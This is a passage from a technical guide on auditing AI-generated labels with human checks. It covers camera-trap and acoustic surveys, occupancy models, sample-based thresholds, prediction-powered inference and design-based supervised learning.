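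A targeted search will usually find more. The team could look at sites with confirmed lynx, and at bobcat labels for which lynx was the classifier's second choice. Disagreements about empty images are also worth checking. In the UK test, the classifier reported animals in 848 images with the reference label "empty". The researcher checked a random 48 of these and found animals in at least five. But a targeted search doesn't measure recall, because the records it covers aren't typical of the rest.

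#### Withholding the estimate

Some categories have too few records for a reliable estimate, however good the labels are. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, tested their method on only the 50 most common birds in one dataset and the 25 most common species in another. They left out extremely rare species because these are difficult to model even with complete labels. If the 50 lynx images came from three visits to two cameras, checking every image in the survey wouldn't produce a useful occupancy estimate.

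In that case, the team should report that it made no estimate, because readers could take a zero or a blank as evidence that the species is absent. It can still publish each confirmed record, since one verified photograph shows that a lynx was there. It should also decide how many confirmed records and sites an estimate requires before seeing the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to publish only the estimates that look plausible.

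Withholding is easy to accept for a species recorded by chance, but in a survey set up to monitor lynx, it leaves the main question unanswered. The team would then do better to spend its money on more cameras in likely lynx habitat, or on genetic tests, than on further review of the same images.

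## Choosing which records people still check

A project can usually review every label in a rare category because there are so few. For common categories, projects usually rely on confidence scores, accepting labels that score above a threshold and sending the rest to people.

### What a threshold leaves behind

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 records and gets 800 wrong. The team ranks the labels by score, splits them into five equal groups, and accepts one or more of the highest-scoring groups without review. People check the rest and correct every error.

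| Share accepted without review | Errors in the last group accepted | Errors left in the dataset | Error rate of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 30 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 70 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 180 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 500 | 800 | 8.0% |

The curve of error rate against the share accepted rises slowly and then steeply, because most of the wrong labels have low scores. Checking only the lowest-scoring fifth removes 500 of the 800 errors. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, each fifth would contain 160 errors and the curve would be a straight line. A team can estimate its own curve from the sample it uses to test calibration.

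If an error has a known cost, the curve also shows where to stop checking. At 5 cents a check and $1 an error, a group is worth checking if more than 5% of its labels are wrong. The two lowest-scoring groups, with 25% and 9% wrong, are above that threshold. Checking the middle group would cost $100 and save only $70.

The 20 errors in the highest-scoring group stay in the dataset unless people check nearly everything. That group could contain many more errors if the classifier consistently mistakes one category for another. If it had also labelled 200 Grévy's zebras as plains zebras with very high scores, at least 2% of the dataset would still be wrong after people checked the other four groups.

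### Setting the threshold from a sample

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate of the whole dataset below a set limit. The labels are "approximately correct" because a few may be wrong, and "probably" because the method has a small chance of exceeding the limit. It works as follows:

1. The team chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate and the risk it will accept of exceeding that rate, such as 5% for each.
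2. It draws records at random from the whole dataset, and experts label them.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong machine labels in the sample that it would have accepted. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the error rate of the finished dataset.
4. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it until the upper limit reaches the tolerated rate.
5. Experts label every record that scores below the threshold.

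In the example with 10,000 records, suppose the team tolerates 3% and has experts label 500. If it accepted 60% of the AI's labels, it would expect about six accepted errors in the sample, which gives an upper limit of about 2.4%. If it accepted 80%, it would expect about 15, and the upper limit would be 4.6%. The team would therefore accept a little over 60%, although the true error rate at 80% is exactly 3%. A larger sample would let it accept closer to 80%, but would take more expert time.

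Trying hundreds of thresholds on the same sample doesn't make a lucky pass more likely here, as it normally would, because accepting more labels can only add errors. The method fails only if the upper limit is too low at the point where the true error rate crosses the tolerated rate, and the chance of that is no more than the risk the team chose in the first step.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though experts then have to label more records. It assumes that the sample is random and the expert labels are right. It covers only the dataset that the team sampled, so next season's images need a new sample.

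The error limit also applies to the dataset as a whole. A 5% limit allows 500 errors in 10,000 records, and all 50 lynx could be among them. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which confident errors waste expert time. Suppose a model is always wrong but confident about zebras, and always right but unsure about antelopes. To reduce the error rate, experts would have to label every antelope before they reached the zebras. They suggest using a small labelled sample to adjust the model's confidence scores separately for each group of records.

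Candès and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with a 5% limit. GPT-4o labelled the texts and gave its confidence, and an older image classifier labelled the photographs. The table compares the method with a fixed cut-off that sends a label to experts if the model's uncertainty is 10% or more. For the sampled threshold, the table shows the error rate that 95% of the runs stayed below.

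| Task | Wrong with AI alone | Fixed cut-off: accepted | Fixed cut-off: wrong | Sampled threshold: accepted | Sampled threshold: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Photographs of objects | 21.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

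The fixed cut-off exceeded the 5% limit in two of the four tasks. In the other two, it saved slightly more expert work than the sampled threshold, but a team couldn't have known it would stay within the limit without checking. The savings on text were small because GPT-4o was often wrong. When Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each news article, the share of articles that experts didn't have to label rose from 14% to 42%.

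This method suits a project whose product is the labelled dataset, but it doesn't limit the error in an estimate made from the labels. On King Island, the threshold that classified the most site-weeks correctly gave the worst estimate of the number of wallabies. A team that knows which estimate it needs can choose which records to check with that estimate in mind.

### One confirmation per species, site and week

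In November 2026, Tabak published simulations based on four camera-trap surveys in the United States, South Africa and Malawi. People had already labelled every image, so Tabak could reveal the labels a few at a time and compare the resulting occupancy estimates with those from a full review.

Tabak compared five ways of choosing what to review: a random selection, images with animals, images spread across the cameras, the least certain labels first, and the suggested labels that an occupancy model would count. When only reviewed images counted as detections, reviewing a random 25% of images gave occupancy estimates off by 0.16 to 0.24 on average. Reviewing the least certain labels first did little better. Confirming the suggested labels that the occupancy model would count gave estimates closest to those from a full review.

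An occupancy model uses only whether a species was recorded at a site in a given week. If a camera photographs deer 40 times in one week, a single confirmed image is enough to show they were there. Checking a blurred image from the same week won't change the estimate, even if its label is the least certain in the survey.

Tabak turned this into a procedure for reviewing "capture events", which are groups of images taken together:

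1. Review two capture events from each camera.
2. Use a model trained on the project's own species to suggest where and when each species appears.
3. For each species, site and week without a confirmed image, review the model's most confident suggestion.
4. Retrain the model and repeat the third step. Stop when a round confirms fewer than one new combination of species, site and week for every five events reviewed.

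At first, reviewers confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new combinations per event. The rate fell below 0.2, the stopping point, once they had confirmed 92–98% of the combinations. By then they had reviewed 15–27% of the images, and occupancy estimates were on average within 0.04 of those from a full review. Tabak suggests planning to review about 1.5 events for each combination that the first step reveals.

Only confirmed images count as detections, so a false positive enters the data only if a reviewer wrongly confirms it. The remaining errors are mostly misses, which occupancy models handle much better. But the simulations used existing labels in place of reviewers, so they left out any new mistakes reviewers might make. Real reviewers may be too ready to approve a high-confidence suggestion, so planting some known errors among the suggestions would be sensible.

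The stopping rule can also mislead a team, because the yield falls both when reviewers have found nearly everything and when the model can't recognise what remains. Suppose there are 100 cameras, and the 200 events in the first step are a random selection. A species that appears in 1% of events has an 87% chance of being among them, but one that appears in 0.1% has only an 18% chance. If reviewers never see a species, the retrained model may never learn to suggest it. A team should therefore check a random sample of the unreviewed events before it stops.

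One confirmed image per week also doesn't show how often an animal visits or when it is active. A team that wants to estimate density or activity patterns needs to select images differently.

### The record expected to change the result most

Haucke and colleagues published a more elaborate method in September 2026, called ACORN (Active Continuous-Score Occupancy Modeling). For each unreviewed record, ACORN calculates how much a reviewer's answer is likely to reduce the uncertainty in the ecological results. Let *H* be the present uncertainty, *a* the chance that the record shows the species, *H*₁ the uncertainty that would remain if the reviewer found the species, and *H*₀ the uncertainty if the reviewer didn't. The expected gain from the review is

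*H* − [*aH*₁ + (1 − *a*)*H*₀]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that lynx live at a site, and the most promising image from it has a 30% chance of showing one. If the reviewer sees a lynx, the chance that the site is occupied rises to 100%. If not, it falls to 14%. Checking the image therefore reduces the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, about the site's occupancy from 0.97 bits to an expected 0.41. At another site, where someone has already confirmed a lynx, an image may have a 50% chance of showing one. Its label is less certain than the first image's, but checking it can't change the estimate of occupancy, which is already 100%.

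ACORN applies this calculation simultaneously to the chance that each site is occupied and to the effects of factors such as elevation on occupancy and detection. It also uses the scores of records that nobody has reviewed. It estimates how scores are distributed when the species is present and when it is absent, then treats each score as evidence for one or the other. Each new batch of reviewed labels improves these estimates.

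Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN on 1,302 sound recordings, most of them ten minutes long, and on camera-trap images grouped by site and day. They compared its results with those from a full set of human labels. The table shows how many recordings or camera-days had to be reviewed for the median species before each result matched the one from the full set. All three columns use the same occupancy model and differ only in the order of review.

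| Result to match | Random order | Highest score first | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: occupancy within 0.10 on average | 305 | 130 | 35 |
| Birds: ranking of sites (correlation of 0.90) | 100 | 25 | 15 |
| Birds: environmental effects on occupancy | 400 | 175 | 60 |
| Birds: effects on detection | 165 | 35 | 45 |
| Camera traps: occupancy within 0.05 on average | 375 | 125 | 50 |
| Camera traps: ranking of sites (correlation of 0.95) | 200 | 75 | 50 |

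The median species therefore needed human review of at most 60 recordings or 50 camera-days. For camera traps, the conclusions about environmental effects matched even without any review.

Reviewing the highest scores first also did well, although it reverses the usual threshold rule. This agrees with Tabak's finding that, when a species is uncommon, confirmed detections are more useful to an occupancy model than resolved uncertain records. However, many of the highest scores come from similar sites and days, so the reviewed records can be repetitive. A team without a statistician could reasonably start with the highest scores and limit how many it reviews from each site.

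#### How much time it saves

Haucke and colleagues estimate that listening to 60 recordings instead of all 1,302 takes 10 hours rather than 217, saving 207 hours per species. For camera traps, they estimate 3.5 hours of review instead of 125.4, at 500 images an hour. Compared with reviewing the highest-scoring records first, ACORN saves 19.2 hours per species on recordings and 5.3 hours on images.

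The large savings apply mainly to surveys with one or a few target species, because the ten hours of review are per species. An expert who listens to every recording once may be able to note all the birds in it. Separate reviews for 50 species would take 500 hours, more than twice as long as listening to everything, although the total would be lower because some recordings could be used for several species.

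Reviewers can save more time by checking only the highest-scoring image from each day. This reduced the number of images 64-fold and barely changed the early results. The same shortcut worked less well for sound. When reviewers checked only the highest-scoring five seconds of every recording, average agreement with the full human labels was 0.90 (1 is perfect), compared with nearly 1 when they listened to whole recordings. If the classifier gives its highest score to the wrong five seconds, the reviewer never hears the real call and marks the species as absent.

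#### When to stop

A team has no full review to compare its results with, so it needs another way to decide when to stop checking. Haucke and colleagues tested two signs that further review is no longer useful: the largest expected gain among the remaining records has fallen below a chosen fraction of its starting value, or the latest labels have hardly changed the results. Each condition has to hold for two consecutive rounds, which guards against stopping after one uninformative batch.

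Both signs worked better than a standard check that the model's calculations have converged, which doesn't show whether more labels would change the answer. The team still has to choose the fractions. A strict setting requires more reviews, while a loose one may end reviewing before the estimated environmental effects are stable. The choice is easier if the team first decides how large a change would matter, such as 0.02 in occupancy.

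#### Where ACORN doesn't apply

The tests left out very rare species. Even the rarest one tested appeared in 20 recordings or on 41 camera-days, so the results don't show that ACORN would work for a lynx seen on three visits. ACORN also requires a classifier that covers the species and a survey with repeated recording periods at each site.

The human labels also had mistakes. Some images had high scores for a species that people had not recorded but that was present. One showed an impala that people had labelled as a plains zebra.

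### When AI readers disagree about money

A project can also run several models and send people the records on which the models disagree. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) tested this on descriptions of grants to US colleges and universities, to estimate how much of the money was for research. Foundations and charities write these descriptions on their tax returns in their own words, such as "Cancer research" or "General support".

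A rule-based classifier and three language models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) each labelled 121,070 different descriptions, which covered grants worth $126.4 billion. The total for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, depending on which one did the labelling. The language models disagreed on 20% of the descriptions, which accounted for 11% of the money.

People who read only the disputed descriptions would miss the mistakes that the models share. When all three language models agreed, they were still wrong on an estimated 2.8% of descriptions. All three misjudged whether the grant was for research in 3.8% of the 651 descriptions that people also labelled. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 0.2%. Agreement between models, like a high score, is therefore not enough reason to exempt a record from every check.

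A list of disputed descriptions also ignores how much money depends on each one. The single word "Education" appeared on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, while many other descriptions covered one small grant. Koomullil therefore combined the two considerations. A statistical model, trained on some human labels, used the votes and the wording to estimate the chance *f* that a description meant research. If *d* is the money that depends on the description, people read it with a probability proportional to

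*d*√[*f*(1 − *f*)]

The square root is largest when *f* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the model's prediction becomes more certain. A $10 million description with *f* at 50% gets a weight of 5, and a $100 million description with *f* at 99% gets about 10. The larger one is about twice as likely to be read, even though the model's prediction for it is nearly certain.

To test the formula, Koomullil hid the human labels for the 651 descriptions and let each method reveal 100. Drawing descriptions in proportion to the money alone gave a typical error of $2.35 billion in the total. The alternative drew the first 25 that way, trained the model on them, and drew the other 75 using a half-and-half mixture of the formula and the money. Its typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% lower. In a version that tuned the model using only the first 25 labels, the reduction was again 42% when the agreed labels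 counted as correct, but between 9% and 36% when one reader's labels or the majority's did.

The formula can also increase the error. With a model that hadn't been trained on human labels and was nearly always certain, the formula alone gave a typical error of $2.39 billion after 100 labels, compared with $1.31 billion for drawing by money. When a model is overconfident, the formula gives its mistakes almost no chance of review. Any mistake that is reviewed then has to stand for many others, which makes the estimate erratic. Mixing in draws by money reduced the error to $1.41 billion. Every record should therefore have a realistic chance of review, however certain the model is.

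Koomullil also tried accepting the most confident labels without review and using the formula only for the rest. Mistakes in the accepted labels affected just 0.2% of the money those labels covered. But when people could read up to 150 more descriptions, the range given by the 95% margin of error contained the true total only 40% of the time. Reading more descriptions narrowed the margin but didn't correct the mistakes in the accepted labels, which the margin didn't account for.

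Choosing records better can only help so much when people disagree about the category. The three human readers agreed on whether a description meant research in 77% of cases, and their separate labels gave totals from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion. After they discussed the cases they had disagreed on, the agreed labels gave $13.5 billion. In a project like this, a clearer definition of "research" would probably help more than reading another few hundred descriptions.

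### Matching the selection to the purpose

Choosing the least certain labels is useful for training. It is a common form of active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it will learn from. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found evidence that active learning can reduce the number of labels needed to train a classifier. Most of the studies simulated the experts by revealing existing labels, so they largely ignored labelling time. An expert may confirm a clear call in seconds but need much longer for an ambiguous one, so halving the number of labels may save much less than half the time.

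Labels chosen for training are also unsuitable for measuring accuracy or setting a threshold. In the example with 10,000 records, a team that checked only the lowest-scoring fifth would find that 25% of the labels were wrong, although the error rate for the whole dataset was 8%. McEwen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the expert budget between training and validation from the start. The same applies to other combinations of purposes. For example, a team that wants both an occupancy estimate and an accuracy figure should check a random sample as well as the targeted records.

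| Purpose of the data | What people should check | When they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled dataset with a limit on its overall error rate | A random sample, then every label below the threshold it sets | When they have checked every label below the threshold |
| Occupancy of many species | Two events per camera, then the most confident suggestion for each unconfirmed species, site and week | When five checks yield fewer than one new confirmation, and a random sample of the rest reveals no missing species |
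| Occupancy of one fairly common species | The records expected to reduce uncertainty most, or the highest scores spread across sites | When two rounds in a row barely change the results |
| A total in money or another amount | Random draws weighted by the amount and the likely error, with a minimum chance for every record | When the margin of error is narrow enough, or the budget runs out |
| Training a classifier | The least certain labels, from varied sites | When accuracy on a separate random sample stops improving |
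| Measuring accuracy | A random sample of the whole dataset, including records marked empty | At a sample size chosen in advance |
| Records that people will act on one by one | Every record where a wrong label would cost more than the check | When no such record remains unchecked |

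## Checking a sample and correcting the estimate

A team can use an audit sample to correct its final result without correcting most of its labels. The errors people find in the sample show how far the machine's labels have shifted the result. Survey statisticians have used this method, called the difference estimator, since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers developed it independently in 2023 and named it prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical for an average or a share.

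### The correction in numbers

The formula has two parts:

corrected estimate = machine's average over all records + average error in the checked sample

A record's error is its true label minus the machine's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A false positive therefore counts as −1, a false negative as +1, and a correct label as 0.

Suppose a classifier labels 8,000 of 100,000 records as positive, or 8%. Experts check 1,000 randomly chosen records and find 25 false positives and 10 false negatives. The average error is (10 − 25)/1,000, or −1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.5%.

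The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another. For the corrected estimate, it is the square root of the variance of the errors divided by the number of checks. Since 965 of the 1,000 errors are zero, the variance is about 0.035 and the standard error is 0.59 percentage points. The 95% range for the corrected estimate is 5.3% to 7.7%.

The team could also ignore the machine and count the positives in the checked sample. If 80 of the 1,000 records had positive labels, 65 would truly be positive, which again gives 6.5%. But the standard error would be 0.78 percentage points, and the range would be 5.0% to 8.0%.

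The machine's labels help because they show whether the sample is typical. If 95 of the 1,000 records happened to have positive labels, about 75 records in the sample would actually be positive, and counting them would give 7.5%. The difference estimator subtracts the full 1.5-point excess in positive labels, which gives 6.0%. This overcorrects, because only about two-thirds of the extra positive labels are right. A weighted version subtracts 0.68 of the excess and gets 6.5%. Survey statisticians call this the generalised regression estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it PPI++. The best weight is close to 1 for a very accurate classifier and close to 0 for a useless one.

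The team can improve the estimate further by choosing where to check. About 31% of the positive labels are wrong, but only 1% of the negative ones. Mozer recommends Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 that puts more checks where the errors vary most. Under this rule, the team checks 280 positive labels and 720 negative ones, then scales up each group's result, as in the hedgehog example.

| How the team uses 1,000 checks | Standard error | Checks needed for the same precision without the machine |
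|---|---|---|
| Counts the positives in a random sample | 0.78 points | 1,000 |
| Difference estimator | 0.59 points | 1,750 |
| Weighted version | 0.52 points | 2,240 |
| 280 checks on positive labels, 720 on the rest | 0.42 points | 3,460 |

Most of the checks still go to the negative labels, because that group is large and its errors are hard to find. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of postings belonged to a category and the machine missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result would depend on them. In that study, removing the misses eliminated all the bias, and removing the false positives eliminated none.

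### What makes the correction valid

The corrected estimate is right on average even when the machine is inaccurate, but its margin of error is then wide. The correction depends on how the team chose and labelled the sample.

Every record needs a known, nonzero chance of being checked, so people can't check only the lowest-scoring labels. They can check those more often if the team weights the errors. If people check one in ten records from a group, each error they find there counts as ten.

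The reference labels must be accurate, because the correction moves the estimate towards the figure the checkers would have reached if they had labelled every record. If they miss a tenth of the true positives, the estimate will settle near 5.9% instead of 6.5%, and checking more records won't correct this error.

The sample must also come from the same data as the estimate. A team may be tempted to use error rates from an earlier survey in the Rogan–Gladen correction:

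true share = (measured share − *w*) / (*R* − *w*)

Here *R* is recall and *w* is the share of negative records that the machine labels positive. In the example, *R* is 85% and *w* is 2.7%, which gives 6.5% again. If the team borrowed *w* from another survey, a value of 2% would give an estimate of 7.3%, and 4% would give 5.0%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends estimating both rates from a sample drawn with the same known probabilities as the main data.

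Changing the model creates the same problem. Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice, so one version may label the checked sample and another the rest. The classifier also shouldn't have been trained on the checked records. If a team has to use the same records for training and checking, it can split them into parts and, for each part, measure the errors of a model trained on the others.

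Even a valid correction to the estimate leaves nearly all the individual labels unchanged. In the example, people fix 35 errors, and roughly 3,500 remain among the 100,000 records. The corrected share doesn't help someone who looks up a single record in the archive. It also gives little information about any one place. If the records came from 500 cameras, each camera would have only about two checked records.

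### How many records to check

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning the sample. How much the machine's labels help depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between those labels and the true ones. When the machine has labelled far more records than people will check, *ρ*² is roughly the share of checks that the weighted correction saves. If *ρ*² is 0.5, the team needs about half as many checks as it would without the machine.

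For a yes-or-no category, the team can calculate *ρ*² from the prevalence *h*, the recall *R*, and the share *b* of all records that the machine labels positive:

*ρ*² = *h*(*R* − *b*)² / [(1 − *h*) *b*(1 − *b*)]

In the example, *h* is 6.5%, *R* is 85% and *b* is 8%, so *ρ*² is 0.55. The number of random checks needed to detect a difference of Δ from a fixed target is then about

*h*(1 − *h*)(1 − *ρ*²) × (2.8/Δ)²

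The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of two percentage points, the team needs about 530 checks with the machine's labels and 1,190 without them. Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many. To compare two similar years, the team needs about twice the original number in each year.

The saving shrinks quickly as a category becomes rarer. The table uses the classifier from the lynx example, which has a recall of 90% and wrongly labels 1% of other records.

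| Prevalence | Checks saved by using the machine's labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 7% |

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Detecting a one-point change in prevalence would take 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without a classifier and 1,296 with the best of the three they tested. That classifier ranked images by risk reasonably well, but its *ρ*² was below 0.05.

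In their study of pancreas cells, the classifier's labels were almost perfect, with a *ρ*² of 0.98, but the number of expert labels needed fell only from 785 to 306. The classifier had just 500 unlabelled cells to work on, so its own average was uncertain. This problem doesn't arise if the classifier has labelled every record that the estimate covers.

The calculation requires rough estimates of recall and prevalence, which a team should get from a small pilot sample. The formulas give overly optimistic results when the team checks only 20 or so records. They also assume that records are independent, which images from the same visit are not, so a camera-trap team should sample visits instead.

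The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of texts checked, so a percentage is a poor guide to how many experts should label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests 5–10%, but 5% is 100 texts in a collection of 2,000 and 50,000 in a collection of a million.

### Extending the correction to regressions

Researchers often want to know how a label relates to something else, such as an author's party or the year. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the correction to regressions. It replaces each record's label with

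*g* + (*S*/*π*)(*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the true label, made from the machine's output and other known facts about the record. *Y* is the human label, *π* is the chance that people check the record, and *S* is 1 if they checked it and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose people check 1% of posts and *g* is 0.7 for one post. The post's value stays at 0.7 if nobody checks it. If someone checks it and finds that it isn't hostile, its value becomes 0.7 + 100 × (0 − 0.7), or −69.3. That number means nothing for a single post, but across all the samples the team could have drawn, the post's value averages zero, its true label. The researcher then runs the regression on these values instead of the machine's labels.

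The regression has to include the groups that the researcher wants to compare. In the earlier example, the machine labelled 34% of party A's posts and 41% of party B's as hostile, when the true share was 30% for both. A separate correction for each party subtracts 4 points from A and 11 from B, which removes the gap. A single correction from a pooled sample subtracts 7.5 points from both and leaves the false 7-point gap. As Mozer shows, checking more records doesn't reduce this bias.

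*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a similar failure in research on online conversations. LLM labels made it look as if addressing someone as "you" led to escalation. Correcting for the model's overall error rates didn't remove the bias, because the errors depended on where a comment came in the conversation. The paper recommends sampling separately from each part of the structure under study.

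### When the human labels are noisy

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tested how mistakes by the people checking the sample affect DSL. In a simulation of 50,000 records, two coders labelled a random 10% and tended to make mistakes on the same difficult records.

DSL badly underestimated the relationship in the regression when the coders' majority label was used as the truth, because a majority vote couldn't remove the mistakes that the coders shared. Across three scenarios, the uncorrected and majority-label methods had errors of 41% to 85% of the true value, and their 95% ranges didn't contain that value in any of 1,000 repetitions.

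The corrected share of positive records was much less affected, with an average error below one percentage point. False positives and false negatives largely offset each other in the total, but they obscured the differences between records. A plausible overall share is therefore not evidence that a regression on the same labels is correct.

Chew and Williams's remedy applies the correction twice. An expert decides the label for some of the checked records, which are again selected with known probabilities. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the machine's. This removed the bias in all three scenarios. In two of them, the typical error was also 10–17% smaller than when the analysis used only the expert's labels. In the hardest scenario, adding the coders' labels gave almost no improvement.

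They suggest having coders check 10–20% of the records and an expert settle 10–25% of those, mostly cases where the coders disagree. The expert must also check some cases where the coders agree, since otherwise shared mistakes would stay hidden. The team also needs to record each selection probability at the time of selection, because the method can't correct for an undocumented selection rule.

These results assume that the expert is right. A further test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments treated the judgments of a separate panel of online workers as correct in deciding which comments were personal attacks. The method recovered that panel's view, which may not be the one a researcher wants.

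### Occupancy models that estimate false positives

An occupancy model needs a different correction, because a single false record can make an empty site look occupied. One solution is to have the model estimate the false-positive rate along with everything else. The simplest version is the Royle–Link model. With *ψ*, *d* and *q* as before (occupancy, the detection rate at occupied sites and the false-record rate at empty ones), the chance of a particular pattern with *k* records in *n* periods is

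*ψdᵏ*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − *ψ*)*qᵏ*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Fitting the model means finding the values that best explain the patterns at all the sites. In the earlier example with 30 periods, the standard model estimated occupancy at about 42% instead of 20%. With the right values, the Royle–Link model would give a site with one record a 1% chance of being occupied and a site with three records an 86% chance.

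This works because occupied sites usually have many more records than empty ones. It becomes unreliable if detection varies a lot, since an occupied site where the animals are quiet can look like an empty site with a few false records. The formula also fits equally well if the "occupied" and "empty" labels are swapped, so the analyst has to specify that *d* is larger than *q*.

#### Howler monkeys in Belize

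Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) compared the main options on one set of recordings in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*. They had placed recorders in the forests of Belize to detect gunshots, but the howls of Yucatán black howler monkeys often triggered them too. They used four-second clips collected around dawn over 28 days at 58 recording points. A classifier scored each clip.

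The team checked more than 4,000 clips to get a benchmark and confirmed monkeys at 32 of the 58 points (55%). They then tested how close each method came to that benchmark with much less checking or none.

In the simplest method, a person checked the highest-scoring clip from every third day at each point and entered the confirmed howls in a standard occupancy model. This meant checking 580 clips, or about 39 minutes of sound. The other methods used models that estimate false positives from yes-or-no detections, daily detection counts, or scores. Some of these models can also use checked clips.

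| Method | Checked clips used | Estimated occupancy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Highest-scoring | 57% | 39–73% |
| Standard model | Random | 26% | 9–54% |
| Royle–Link model | None | 56% | 42–69% |
| Royle–Link with checked clips as a second survey | Highest-scoring | 58% | 45–71% |
| Royle–Link with "certain" and "uncertain" detections | Highest-scoring | 68% | 52–81% |
| Detection counts | None | 30% | 19–42% |
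| Scores, Rhinehart version | None | 72% | 60–83% |
| Scores, Rhinehart version | Highest-scoring | 53% | 39–66% |
| Scores, Kéry and Royle version | None | 91% | 82–97% |

Several false-positive models did as well as the standard one, and the Royle–Link model did so without any checking. But an analyst without the benchmark couldn't have known which estimates to believe. The Royle–Link estimate stayed within 14 percentage points of the benchmark at thresholds above 0.25, but was up to 45 points off at lower thresholds. The count model and the Kéry and Royle model failed to reach a stable estimate once they included checked clips.

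Katsis and colleagues therefore concluded that it was more practical to check the highest-scoring clips and use a standard model. The threshold mattered much less, and a person had confirmed every detection.

Checking the highest-scoring clips is safe in the standard model, even though the selection isn't random, because the checked clips serve only to confirm that monkeys were present, and the model treats everything else as a possible miss. It isn't safe if the model uses the same clips to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, because high-scoring clips are unusually reliable. At a threshold of 0.01, the model with "certain" and "uncertain" detections estimated occupancy at 97% with the highest-scoring clips and 16% with random ones.

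The monkeys were a favourable case. Their howls carry for more than a kilometre, and the classifier had 92% precision and 85% recall at the threshold the team used. For a quiet animal or a poor classifier, people might have to listen to many more clips to confirm each site, so a false-positive model could be the better choice. The comparison also didn't test whether the models correctly estimated how habitat affects occupancy.

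Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, used a statistical model of this kind to study the body condition of deer in North Carolina, on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI model scored 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which would have taken a person more than five months. The statistical model combined the AI's confidence scores with human scores and estimated how each related to the deer's true condition. Bucks in the mating season were in better condition than other deer, as the researchers had expected. But the analysis included only 92 human scores, so it relies heavily on the model's assumptions about how the AI makes mistakes, whereas the difference estimator needs no such assumptions.

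### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues found that correction can make researchers miss real differences. On text-labelling tasks, they tested DSL and confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people check more of the labels that are likely to be wrong. When they simply combined human and machine labels, they found a difference in 30–38% of cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5%, the rate that the significance test allows, with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

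*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports the first half of this result. It simulated AI models that grade answers and favour one group over another. Corrected tests kept false findings near 5%, even when the bias was severe.

Baumann and colleagues describe the missed effects as an inherent statistical trade-off, not a failure of the method. In the two-party example, if people check 500 posts from each party, the corrected gap is zero, plus or minus about 4.4 points. The uncorrected gap, based on 100,000 posts from each party, is 7 points, plus or minus 0.4. With so few checks, the corrected analysis would often miss a real gap of 4 points. The uncorrected analysis seems more sensitive only because its margin of error ignores the machine's bias.

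But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because 1,000 human labels did best on their own in these tests. If the information in the checked sample were the only limit, adding the machine's labels with a suitable weight should rarely make the results worse. Part of the reason may be that the datasets were small. No task used more than about 10,000 texts, and several used fewer than 2,000, so 1,000 human labels already covered much of the data. The correction also has to estimate its own settings from the sample, which adds some noise.

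A newer test gave a more favourable result. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label three sets of texts. They compared human labels alone with DSL, which used either the model's chosen label or its stated probability for each category. The table gives the typical error of the regression results in percentage points, with the range across the three models.

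| Texts | Texts people labelled | Human labels alone | DSL with chosen labels | DSL with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 100 of 3,575 | 12.4 | 10.8–11.5 | 10.4–11.3 |
| Online comments | 300 of 2,974 | 5.2 | 4.8–4.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Protest reports | 450 of 4,271 | 5.2 | 4.3–4.4 | 4.1–4.3 |

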